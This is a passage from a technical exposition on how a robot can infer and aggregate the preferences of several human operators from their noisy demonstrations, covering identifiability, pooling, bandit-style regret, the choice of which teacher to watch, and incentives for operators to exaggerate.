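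Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula from different directions. They stress that it gives only the differences between an operator's values. Adding 0.1 to every value would leave the pull rates unchanged. The unit-sum convention fixes the missing constant, since with gaps of 0.2 and 0.6, only (0.6, 0.4, 0) adds up to 1. So if the robot knows β and has unlimited demonstrations from both operators, it can recover the whole table and find the kitchen.

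A worse performer can be a better teacher beyond this example too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that noisy choice can reveal everything about a reward in cases where rational choice reveals nothing. Suppose someone always prefers the same one of two actions, by an amount the robot doesn't know. A rational person takes that action every time, whatever the amount, while how often a noisy person takes it depends on the amount.

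They also simulated people with several kinds of irrationality in 20 small random tasks. With enough data, every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses had some setting at which the robot learned more than it did from a rational person. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead removed about half of the robot's uncertainty about the true reward. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none, because that driver behaved much the same under all four rewards.

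The benefit disappears when operators become very reliable, because they are then, for practical purposes, as uninformative as perfect ones. At β = 10, operator 1 still pulls arm 2 in about 12 per cent of rounds. At β = 50, they pull it about once in 22,000 rounds, so at ten demonstrations a day the robot would see it about once in six years.

### How many demonstrations the robot needs

With a limited number of demonstrations, the observed frequencies differ from the true pull rates by chance. If an operator gives n demonstrations and pulls arms a and b at rates p_a and p_b, the standard error of the estimated gap between the two arms, which is the typical size of the mistake, is roughly

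(1/β) × √( (1/p_a + 1/p_b) / n )

The robot needs the gap for the group, so it combines the estimates for both operators. The table gives the errors at β = 2. The true gap is 0.2 in both columns.

| Demonstrations from each operator | Error in operator 1's gap between arms 1 and 2 | Error in the summed gap between arms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.06 |

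Ten demonstrations from each operator are close to useless. The chance that operator 1 never pulls arm 3 in ten tries is about one in five, and the formula can't be used without any pulls of that arm. With 100 each, the error is still about as large as the gap, and arm 2 ranks first about three times in four. With 1,000 each, it nearly always ranks first.

The error for the group is larger because operator 2 seldom pulls arm 1, so it is hard to estimate how they value it. More data from operator 1 doesn't help with this. If operator 2 gives only ten demonstrations, the error in the summed gap stays near 0.49 even with unlimited demonstrations from operator 1.

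Some reliability helps, since people who pull at random reveal nothing either. After 1,000 demonstrations from each operator, the same formula gives an error in the summed gap of about 0.11 at β = 1, 0.06 at β = 2, 0.04 at β = 5 and 0.07 at β = 10. The best teachers in this example are people who get it right about 70 per cent of the time. (The figure for β = 10 is rough, because the robot would see each operator's least favourite arm only about twice.)

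### When the robot doesn't know how reliable people are

All of these estimates divide by β, and a robot rarely has an independent measure of it. Suppose operator 1 pulls the three arms 51, 34 and 15 per cent of the time, and the robot knows these rates exactly. Each of the following people would pull the arms at these rates.

| | β | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic, with strong preferences | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
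| More careful, with mild preferences | 4 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Very careful, with very mild preferences | 8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Every row adds up to 1, apart from rounding. The unit-sum convention fixes the constant that the pull rates leave open, but nothing fixes the scale. The robot can rule out a β below 2, because that would require a negative utility for arm 3, but it can't rule out any β above 2. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem for players in competitive games. Multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, and a wrong guess about the noise biases the scale of the inferred rewards.

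With two principals, this can change the decision. Let operator 2 pull the arms at the mirror-image rates of 15, 34 and 51 per cent, and let β₁ and β₂ be the two operators' reliabilities. Halving someone's β doubles the gaps between their utilities, so each person's gaps count in proportion to 1/β. The summed utility of arm 3 minus that of arm 2 works out as

0.4/β₂ − 0.8/β₁

which is positive when β₁ is more than twice β₂. So if operator 1 is more than twice as reliable as operator 2, the robot should clean operator 2's study. If operator 2 is more than twice as reliable as operator 1, it should clean operator 1's. The kitchen is best only in between. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, so the weights between people are uncertain even after the designers have adopted a convention that was supposed to settle them.

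The calculation also suggests a partial remedy, because the robot needs only the ratio between the operators' values of β, not the values themselves. If it assumes that everyone is equally reliable, it picks the kitchen whatever the common value is. But if that assumption is false, it gives extra weight to whoever is more consistent, because it mistakes their consistency for a stronger preference. Operators may therefore have a motive to look more decisive than they are.

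Economists have argued about whether choice data can support such comparisons. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* found that, on all ten data sets it examined, models that let some people choose more randomly than others fit better than models that let only tastes vary. *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* accepts that people differ in how randomly they choose, but argues that attempts to separate this from differences in taste are misguided. The algebra above supports the second paper, at least for a robot that sees only which arm people pull.

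Other conventions do determine β. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the utility of each person's worst outcome to 0 and of their best to 1. On that scale, all three people in the table have utilities (1, 0.67, 0) and a β of 1.2. This convention treats the three as equivalent, so it doesn't identify which one the operator is. Unit-sum weights can also work when they apply to features instead of arms, as in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which deals with adapting AI models to individual users. There, each user's feature weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and choices between sufficiently varied options determine both the weights and the noise. This works because raising every feature weight by the same amount changes how someone chooses between options with different features, while raising every arm's utility by the same amount doesn't affect their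 choices.

Models of families' preferences in school choice research also do not determine the zero or the scale of utility. Researchers sometimes fix the scale by measuring preferences in the distance a family would travel. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) warns that using this scale does not justify adding up utilities across students, because families cannot transfer distance to one another.

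The noise model could also be wrong. Operator 1 might often pull arm 1 because its lever is the nearest. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if people fall back on defaults when they aren't paying attention, then for any reward, some set of defaults makes it consistent with the observed choices, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. Chan and colleagues found that when a simulated person had a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness, a robot that treated the bias as ordinary noise could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations. But they also found that modelling roughly the right kind of bias was often enough, even with the wrong settings.

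### Separate inference and pooled inference

The robot can pool all the demonstrations and infer a single reward, instead of inferring each operator's reward separately. The mechanism that Fickinger and colleagues attack in their experiments does this. Pooling is attractive when demonstrations are scarce and the operators want the same thing.

If the operators want different things, treating their pooled choices as those of one noisy person can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In the running example at β = 2, the pooled pull rates are 33, 34 and 33 per cent. A robot that treats them this way infers that the person is almost indifferent, with a utility gap of about 0.015 in favour of arm 2. The gap in the average of the two operators' true utilities is 0.1, so the robot picks the right arm but by much too small a margin.

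At β = 10, the pooled rates are 44, 12 and 44 per cent, so the robot concludes that arm 2 is clearly the worst, when it is the best. Inferring each operator's preferences separately from the same data would identify arm 2 as the best. Pooling ranks arm 2 first only if 2e^(0.4β) is greater than e^(0.6β) + 1, which holds for β below about 2.4. Above that, the pooled estimate gets worse as operators choose their preferred arms more reliably.

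The mistake comes from treating disagreement between people as randomness within one person. A similar mistake may occur in analyses of ordinary choice data. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tests the standard assumption that choice probabilities depend only on how far apart the options are in utility. Differences between individuals explained departures from this assumption well. The explanation did not require some options to be hard to compare, although the departures can look like evidence of that.

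Separate inference requires the robot to know who is driving. If it doesn't, it can try to group demonstrations that seem to have the same goal, as some earlier work on demonstrators with several intentions did. This seems feasible for long drives in distinctive styles, but it can't work for single pulls of an arm, because a pull of arm 2 looks the same whoever makes it.

### Teachers who nearly agree

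Pooling has a proper justification when people differ only slightly. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that there is one underlying reward with feature weights w*, and that teacher i acts on weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where the noise terms ηᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution. The noise is in what people want. Each teacher then behaves optimally for their own slightly wrong weights. The robot sees one sequence of actions from each and has to do well according to w*, not according to the teachers' individual rewards.

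They compare the robot with a "uniform mixture", which picks a teacher at random and copies that teacher's policy throughout. If there are enough teachers and the sequences are long enough, any algorithm that matches the pooled feature counts, such as Abbeel and Ng's method or maximum entropy, earns nearly the same reward under w* as the mixture. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95 per cent confidence and an allowed error of 1 on a scale where total reward can reach about 32, the bound on the number of teachers is about 266,000. That many are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough in practice.

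Matching the mixture is worthwhile only if the mixture is good. When the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the mixture's expected shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to dσ, where d is the number of features. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which the shortfall grows in proportion to d. Adding teachers doesn't eliminate the shortfall, because some of them have poor policies, which remain part of the mixture.

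In the worst case, no algorithm can work out the best policy from the pattern of disagreement among teachers. Noothigattu and colleagues, who report that they spent considerable effort trying to prove the opposite, show this with an example that has one state and three actions. Action a has features (0.5, 0.5), b has (1, −δ/2) and c has (−δ/2, 1), and the underlying weights on the two features are equal and positive. Action a is then the best because it is moderately good on both features. But the noise makes many teachers care mainly about one feature, so they prefer b or c. For a suitable δ, exactly a third of teachers prefer each action. If two more features are added, with the same numbers assigned to different actions, a second set of underlying weights also splits the teachers into thirds but makes b the best. Even with infinitely many teachers, an algorithm could not tell which set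 of weights was the true one.

In one-state tasks, the robot can sometimes identify the best action from the teachers' favourites. If the noise is Gaussian and the arms' features are varied enough, a standard optimisation method finds the weights that would produce the observed share of teachers favouring each arm. In one test with 500 simulated teachers, arm 1 was worth 2 and the other two arms were worth 2 − δ each. For δ below about 1, arm 1 was not the most popular, so choosing the most popular arm usually failed. The algorithm found arm 1 every time over much of that range, even when hardly any teacher chose it, but it became unreliable when δ was very close to zero.

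This comes close to solving the hidden compromise in one respect. When rewards are linear in the features, summing everyone's rewards amounts to using their average weights, and with many teachers and noise that averages to zero, that average is w*. The shared reward and the utilitarian sum therefore lead to the same policy. The assumption about how people's weights vary around the average makes recovery possible.

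Real conflict violates that assumption. Suppose 500 perfectly reliable people, half with operator 1's tastes and half with operator 2's, make choices, and the features record which arm the robot pulls. Half of them choose arm 1, half choose arm 3 and none choose arm 2. If tastes varied independently around a common centre, some people would favour arm 2 by chance unless its underlying weight was very low, so the algorithm ranks arm 2, the kitchen, last. In the true population, anyone who likes arm 1 more than average likes arm 3 less than average, and everyone likes arm 2 equally. With only two operators, there is no distribution to fit. Noothigattu and colleagues deliberately exclude this case, arguing that a policy combining wildly different rewards may not be coherent.

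### Later results on several experts

Most later work still assumes a shared reward and examines when several experts can determine it better than one. The question matters mainly in tasks with changing states, where a further ambiguity arises. Adding a small reward when someone reaches a room and subtracting the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when they leave doesn't affect how they should behave. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that for a noisy demonstrator with known noise, every reward that explains the behaviour differs from the true one only by adjustments of this kind. The ambiguity is harmless if the robot adds up several people's rewards and acts in the same task they did, because the sum of their adjustments is another of the same kind, but it may matter if someone then rearranges the rooms.

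Observing experts in different circumstances can remove ambiguity about the reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) consider two experts with the same reward who act in environments with different transition rules, or who discount the future differently. They build a matrix from the two sets of rules and discount factors, and prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix is one less than its number of columns. They also show that no number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. The robot may still be able to act well in some new environments without knowing the exact reward.

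Other experts share a reward but perform badly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best. The robot keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the limits are tight enough and the demonstrations varied enough, the set narrows to rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even though nobody demonstrated that policy. In some cases, this method's error becomes arbitrarily small while maximum entropy can retain a fixed error.

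The same logic fails when people's preferences conflict. If the two operators in the running example are assumed to be perfect, every reward consistent with their demonstrations gives arms 1 and 3 the same value and arm 2 no more than that. This rules out the average of their true utilities, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), unless someone specifies in advance that each operator may fall 0.1 short of the group's best. That figure depends on how much the operators value the kitchen, which is what the robot is trying to find out. Even with that allowance, (0.5, 0, 0.5) is also consistent with the demonstrations.

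When people have different rewards, watching operator 2 reveals nothing about operator 1 without an assumption that links their rewards. The identification results then apply to one person at a time, so each operator has to act in several environments. Rawat and Rust describe seeing the same person in different environments as a luxury, but a remote-controlled robot might be able to arrange it. Suppose it offers operator 1 a choice between the kitchen and a gamble that leads to their own study with probability q and to operator 2's study otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.6q to operator 1 and the kitchen is worth 0.4, so they switch to the gamble when q passes 2/3. By varying q, the robot can learn that the kitchen lies two thirds of the way in value from operator 1's worst room to their best, even if they never make a mistake.

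That rules out (1, 0, 0), under which the operator would take the gamble at any q above zero. But someone with utilities (0.47, 0.37, 0.17) would also switch at 2/3. Gambles can show where the kitchen falls between a person's own best and worst options, but not how much the difference between those options matters to them compared with how much it matters to someone else.

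## When the robot should stop watching and act

A robot learns about its principals only while one of them is driving it, and the person driving usually takes it where they want to go. In the example with two studies and a kitchen, most demonstrations end with a clean study, although a clean kitchen would be better for the pair. A robot that stops watching too early may commit to the wrong room permanently, while one that watches for too long spends most of its time doing what individuals want rather than what is best for the group.

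### Bandits and regret

The multi-armed bandit is the standard model of a choice between learning and acting. In each of T rounds, a player pulls one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm gives random rewards around a fixed average, which the player does not know at the start. The player can pull an unfamiliar arm to gain information, which is called exploration, or pull the arm with the best rewards so far to gain reward, which is called exploitation.

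The usual measure of a strategy is its regret, the reward it can expect to lose by not knowing the best arm from the start:

regret = T × (average reward of the best arm) − expected total reward

With two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, regret is Δ times the expected number of pulls of the worse arm. If a player keeps pulling the worse arm in a fixed share of rounds, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Good strategies keep regret to a multiple of log T, which grows very slowly, and no strategy can beat that rate on every problem. One simple strategy, explore-then-commit, tries the arms for a while and then repeats whichever looked best.

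### The bandit apprentice

Fickinger and colleagues adapt the bandit to a robot with several operators, in a game they call the multi-principal bandit apprentice. It has these rules:

- Each arm gives each operator a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and each operator's rewards add up to 1.
- The operators know their own rewards from the start, so they have nothing to explore.
- In each round, the robot either hands control to one operator, who pulls an arm, or pulls an arm itself.
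- When an operator pulls an arm, the robot sees which arm it was. It never sees anyone's reward.

The welfare of an arm is the average of the operators' rewards, and regret is the welfare lost compared with always pulling the arm with the highest welfare. In the running example, the arms have welfare 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which are half the sums used so far. Each pull of arm 1 or arm 3 adds 0.1 to the regret, whether an operator or the robot makes it.

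The robot sees no rewards, so unlike an ordinary bandit player it learns nothing from its own pulls and has to give up a turn whenever it needs information. At β = 2 each operator pulls arm 2 about 34 per cent of the time, so the average loss from a round of watching is 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066. If the robot could see both operators' rewards, it could pull each arm once, lose 0.2 in total, and clean the kitchen from then on.

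### Helping one person who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduced a forerunner of the bandit apprentice with a single human. The human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The robot sees the suggestion but not the reward. It can therefore observe what the human wants without giving up its own choice of arm.

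Suppose the human already knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, with some mistakes. The robot can then pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret of this rule stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If f* is how often the human suggests the best arm and fᵢ is how often they suggest arm i, the limit is the sum, over all the worse arms, of

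(best reward − reward of i) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

For operator 1 alone at β = 2, this comes to 12 for arm 2 and 6 for arm 3, or 18 in total. Arm 2 contributes more, even though it is the smaller mistake, because the operator suggests it nearly as often as their favourite and the robot takes longer to tell the two apart.

The main case of interest is a human who is still learning what they like. This human adjusts after seeing each reward, and some ways of adjusting are much easier to assist than others. One simple habit is to stay with an arm after it gives a reward and switch after it doesn't. Someone who does this alone keeps pulling bad arms forever, so their regret grows linearly. But each choice reveals whether the last pull gave a reward, so a robot that knows the habit can infer every reward and play as well as the best bandit strategy.

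The experiments used four arms that each paid 1 or 0, over 50 rounds, with simulated humans. The stay-or-switch human, with a robot trained to assist them, had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy playing alone. However, a robot trained on the wrong kind of human could lower the reward. For one type of learner, help from a robot with the right model raised the reward by 2.1, while help from a robot that assumed the learner already knew the best arm lowered it by 4.0.

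In another version, which is closer to the bandit apprentice, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm or lets the human pull one, so watching uses up a turn. When the human was still learning, the trained robots first pulled the arms evenly so that the human could find out what each was worth, then watched the human choose, and finally pulled the arm that seemed best. When the human already knew the rewards, the robots skipped the first phase, leaving something close to explore-then-commit. The stay-or-switch habit also became less useful, because the robot could no longer see the human's choice without letting the human pull that arm.

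### Perfect operators, and regret that never levels off

Fickinger and colleagues state two theorems about explore-then-commit robots whose human operators never make mistakes. With one human, regret is zero because the human's first pull is their best arm, so the robot loses no reward by watching that pull and can copy it for the rest of the game.

With several humans, regret is linear in T for some utilities. We can show this with two cases that the robot cannot tell apart. In the first, both operators value the kitchen, with utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). In the second, neither operator cares about it, and their utilities are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose the robot pulls arm 2 with probability q and one of the other arms otherwise.

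| | Both value the kitchen | Neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of arm 1 or arm 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Welfare of arm 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected loss per round | 0.1 × (1 − q) | 0.5 × q |

The operators behave identically in both cases, so the robot must use the same q in both. Lowering q increases the loss in the first case, and raising it increases the loss in the second, so the best hedge makes the two losses equal. This gives q = 1/6 and a loss of 0.5/6, or about 0.083, per round. Watching doesn't help, because the operator then pulls arm 1 or arm 3, which amounts to q = 0. Averaging q over the whole game shows that every strategy, not only explore-then-commit, loses at least T/12 in one of the two cases.

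The loss can be larger. If the operators' utilities were (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0, 0.49, 0.51), so that each liked the kitchen almost as much as their own study, the best hedge would pull arm 2 about a third of the time and lose 0.16 per round. But the theorem is about the worst case, and shows only that every strategy serves some people badly forever. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has no regret in the running example, and if two operators have the same favourite, one demonstration from each is enough to identify it.

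### When to take over from operators who make mistakes

Noisy operators eventually reveal the kitchen, so the robot can hope to stop watching at a sensible time. Suppose that watching costs ρ per round, that committing to the wrong arm costs Δ per round, and that the chance of choosing wrongly after n rounds of watching is about e^(−cn), where c says how quickly the evidence builds up. When T is much larger than n, the expected loss is about

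ρn + ΔT e^(−cn)

One more round of watching adds ρ to the first term and takes about cΔT e^(−cn) off the second. The robot should stop when these are equal, which gives

n ≈ ln(ΔcT/ρ) / c

For the running example at β = 2, ρ is 0.066 and Δ is 0.1. The value of c depends on how accurately the robot can estimate the summed gap between arms 1 and 2. After n rounds split evenly between the operators, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.7/√n. The true gap is 0.2, or about 0.075√n standard errors. The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds z standard errors falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so c is about 0.0028.

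| Rounds in the game | Rounds of watching | Expected loss | Loss if the robot only ever watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 520 | 58 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 1,350 | 113 | 660 |
| 100,000 | 2,200 | 167 | 6,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 222 | 66,000 |

Every tenfold increase in the length of the game adds about 830 rounds of watching, so regret grows with log T, as it does in a classical bandit. In short games, the robot has little time to benefit from what it learns. In games shorter than about 240 rounds, the formula gives a negative number, and the robot may as well guess. At ten rounds a day, a game of 10,000 rounds lasts a little under three years, and the robot watches for the first four and a half months.

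The formula errs towards caution because e^(−cn) overstates the chance of a mistake. If we use the normal distribution directly, the best time to take over in a game of 10,000 rounds is after about 940 rounds, with an expected loss of 82. The expected loss rises only to 94 if the robot waits for 1,350 rounds, but to 124 if it stops watching at 500, so it seems better to watch somewhat too long than to stop much too early. Longer watching can also give operators more reason to be honest, because they then lose more by giving a false demonstration.

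The operators' reliability matters a good deal. For 10,000 rounds, the same formula gives about 680 rounds of watching and a loss of 61 at β = 5, and about 1,500 rounds and a loss of 175 at β = 10. As β rises further, informative mistakes become so rare that c falls towards zero, and no game is long enough for the robot to find the kitchen. If both operators could instead suggest an arm in every round without adding to the loss, as in the forerunner with one human, regret at β = 2 would level off at about 18.

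### Stopping without knowing the gap

A robot that could calculate n from this formula would already know Δ and c, which depend on the utilities it is trying to learn. It needs a rule that responds to the evidence as it comes in. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out how much such rules gain in a classical bandit with two arms and normally distributed rewards. For long games, the lowest achievable regret is a multiple of log(T)/Δ:

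| | Explore for a fixed time, then commit | Explore until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | Mix exploring and exploiting freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player knows the gap Δ | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Player doesn't know the gap | no suitable fixed time | 4 | 2 |

Letting the evidence decide when to stop cuts regret to a quarter if the player knows the gap. Committing at all still doubles it, because a player who has committed can't change course when the chosen arm starts to disappoint. (*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), which restates these bounds, notes that they require the player to alternate between the arms while exploring. Otherwise a player could explore cleverly for the whole game and still count as using explore-then-commit.)

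The first lesson carries over to the bandit apprentice, but the second does not. In a classical bandit, exploiting an arm also produces new evidence about it, whereas the apprentice robot gets no new evidence when it acts. If the robot plans to act in one round and watch an operator in the next, it could instead watch that operator first and then act with at least as much information. Repeating this swap moves all the watching to the start. So if the operators' habits don't change and early rewards count no more than late ones, some strategy that watches first and then commits is at least as good as any other. The robot should still use the evidence it gathers to decide when to stop watching.

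Very small gaps cause more trouble here than in a classical bandit. Imagine a house with two shared rooms that the operators value almost equally. The robot has to watch for a long time to learn which is better, and meanwhile the operators keep cleaning their own studies, so watching still costs about ρ per round. After n rounds, the robot can't reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√n, so it risks a total loss of about

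ρn + T/√n

This is smallest when n is proportional to (T/ρ)^(2/3), and the loss then grows as ρ^(1/3) × T^(2/3). A classical player with two nearly equal arms loses almost nothing by trying both, which is why Garivier and colleagues can guarantee regret of order √T at worst. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a weaker bound, of order T^(2/3), for a player who explores for a fixed T^(2/3) rounds without knowing the gap.

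The same T^(2/3) rate appears when a player must give up reward to get information. In the "active bandits" of *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the player sees a reward only after giving up a fixed amount c, which counts towards regret. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later result that the best achievable regret in this kind of problem is proportional to c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For the apprentice robot, c is ρ, the welfare it gives up by letting somebody else act.

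### Whom to hand control to

The robot also chooses who drives while it watches. Most research on this choice assumes that the teachers want the same thing and differ only in reliability. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), a learner decides which teacher should compare two items. It knows each teacher's β and picks the teacher whose answer should improve its estimate most. This is often not the most reliable teacher, because mistakes reveal how much better one item is than the other, as they do with noisy operators.

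One simulation used 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Over 100 queries, choosing the teacher this way gave more accurate estimates than always asking the most reliable one or asking at random. The best β also fell as learning went on. Reliable teachers were most useful at the start, for finding out which of two items was better, and less reliable ones were most useful later, for estimating how much better it was.

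*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses in each round between taking an action, whose reward it doesn't see, and asking a teacher. In the main test, the system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which types of paper were more relevant. One professor answered at random, one almost at random (rationality parameter β = 0.01) and one almost perfectly (β = 50). The system planned several steps ahead and earned more discounted reward over 1,000 rounds than versions that asked questions for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 rounds, then stopped asking and only acted.

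Much of this gain probably came from letting the planning system choose which teacher to ask, rather than when to ask. The fixed-window versions always consulted the second professor, who would prefer a paper type worth 8 to one worth 1 only about 52 per cent of the time. When the system could choose when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to find the best conference. In a second experiment, about COVID-19 vaccines, a policy that vaccinated people at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more reward than the planning system, although it never learned which vaccine worked best.

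With several principals, the robot has to divide its attention, even if one is a better teacher, because each operator's demonstrations show only what that operator wants. Suppose the robot knows that operator 1 has β = 10 and operator 2 has β = 2. It should spend more time on operator 1, even though operator 2 is more erratic, because the hardest thing to learn is how little operator 1 values arm 3, which they pull about once in 460 rounds. By the earlier formula, the squared error for the gap between arms 2 and 3 after a single demonstration is about 4.7 for operator 1 and 1.2 for operator 2. The total error is smallest when each operator's share of the turns is proportional to the square root of these numbers, so operator 1 should get about two thirds of the turns. If both had β = 2, the robot should split the turns evenly.

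### Bandits that serve several people and see their rewards

Other researchers have studied bandits in which every pull affects several people and the player sees each person's reward, so watching takes no separate turn. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, maximise the Nash product of everyone's expected rewards, so their player has to learn a probability distribution over arms rather than a single best arm.

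For N people and K arms, earlier explore-then-commit methods had regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring other factors. Methods based on upper confidence bounds rate each arm as highly as the evidence plausibly allows, so they keep trying uncertain arms. One such method achieved regret of order √T, but nobody knew how to run it efficiently. Jones and colleagues found an efficient version with regret of order √(NKT) + NK, up to logarithmic factors.

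These rates depend on how one measures the product. If ten people each expect 0.5, their Nash product is about 0.001, so even a terrible policy can't add much regret. Taking the tenth root brings the value back to 0.5. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) cites a 2024 result that, when the Nth root is taken for N people, regret grows as T^((N−1)/N), which is √T for two people and T^0.9 for ten.

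Ahmed and Ghasemi study a harder problem that is closer to the apprentice's. In each round, the player offers two arms and sees only which one each user prefers. A user's score for an arm is twice the probability that they prefer it to their favourite, so the favourite scores 1. To learn how much a user likes a compromise, the player has to offer it alongside that user's favourite, which may score 0 for everyone else. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that, for some sets of users, this forces regret of at least order T^(2/3) over T rounds, and they give an explore-then-commit method that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. A robot faces a similar problem when it has to let operators clean their own studies to learn about the kitchen.

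In simulations with ten users and ten arms, the explore-then-commit method had a Nash regret of 202, against 405 for the best method that maximised the sum. The worst-off user did about 50 per cent better than when the sum was maximised, and the average user did 3 per cent worse. Giving each user's favourite an equal share of the turns helped the worst-off user slightly more, but the average user lost much more.

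Fairness may not explain slow learning in every such result. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, study players who share information over an unreliable network. They prove regret of order √T, whatever the gaps between arms, for avoiding arms that are worse in every respect, and T^(3/4) for maximising the Nash product. They attribute the difference to fairness. But the guarantees are for two particular algorithms and use different kinds of regret. Jones and colleagues also reach √T for the Nash product when one player sees everything, so limited information seems at least as likely an explanation.

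Xu and colleagues let the player check some arms before deciding, with a penalty that grows with the number of checks. Their player assigns a different arm to each person, so a compromise need not be a single arm that everybody shares. "Nash regret" can also refer to a geometric mean over rounds instead of over people, as in Ghosh (2026), *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*. This version protects people who arrive in early rounds from a player who is still experimenting. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a result that even uniform exploration followed by standard upper confidence bounds comes close to the best possible regret of this kind. Neither paper addresses a lasting disagreement between the same two people.

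Learning can be hard even when nobody disagrees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies one human and one assistant who share a reward over T rounds. The human's preferences may change from round to round, and the assistant sees the human's action and then the reward. The two have to develop a code in which actions convey preferences, but there are too many possible codes to search. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose regret is of order T^(3/4), or √T if the two agree on a code book in advance. Regret here is measured against 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer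 science is false. The human's algorithm changes its policy only rarely, to give the assistant time to adapt. The assistant's algorithm relies on seeing the shared reward after every round, which a robot in the bandit apprentice never sees.

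## Why an operator may demonstrate something other than what they want

The noisy operators considered so far passed over their favourite arm by accident. An operator who knows that a robot is learning from them can also pass it over deliberately, or drive to it more often than their preferences would explain.

Suppose the robot watches both operators in the running example long enough to infer their utilities, then repeats the arm with the highest total utility. Their true utilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), so if both drive as the noisy-choice model predicts at β = 2, the robot settles on the kitchen and each gets 0.4. But operator 1 can imitate someone with utilities (1, 0, 0) by cleaning their own study 79 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent. The inferred totals become 1, 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot cleans operator 1's study from then on. The table gives each operator's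 utility, with operator 1's first.

| | Operator 2 drives normally | Operator 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 drives normally | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| Operator 1 exaggerates | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The operators face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but if both exaggerate, the two studies tie, the robot tosses a coin, and each operator gets only 0.3 on average. If Operator 2 is honest, Operator 1 can win with a mild exaggeration. Operator 1's study only has to appear to be worth more than 0.7 to them, which at β = 2 means cleaning the kitchen in about 26 per cent of rounds instead of 34. Over 100 demonstrations, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

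### Strategies that are best whatever the others do

A strategy is dominant if it serves a player at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism straightforward if it gives every operator a dominant strategy. Write ψₕ for the way operator h demonstrates, ψ₋ₕ for the way everyone else does, and Uₕ for h's total expected reward. The mechanism is straightforward if every h has some ψₕ* such that

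Uₕ(ψₕ*, ψ₋ₕ) ≥ Uₕ(ψₕ, ψ₋ₕ) for all ψₕ and all ψ₋ₕ

Nobody then has to guess how the others will drive.

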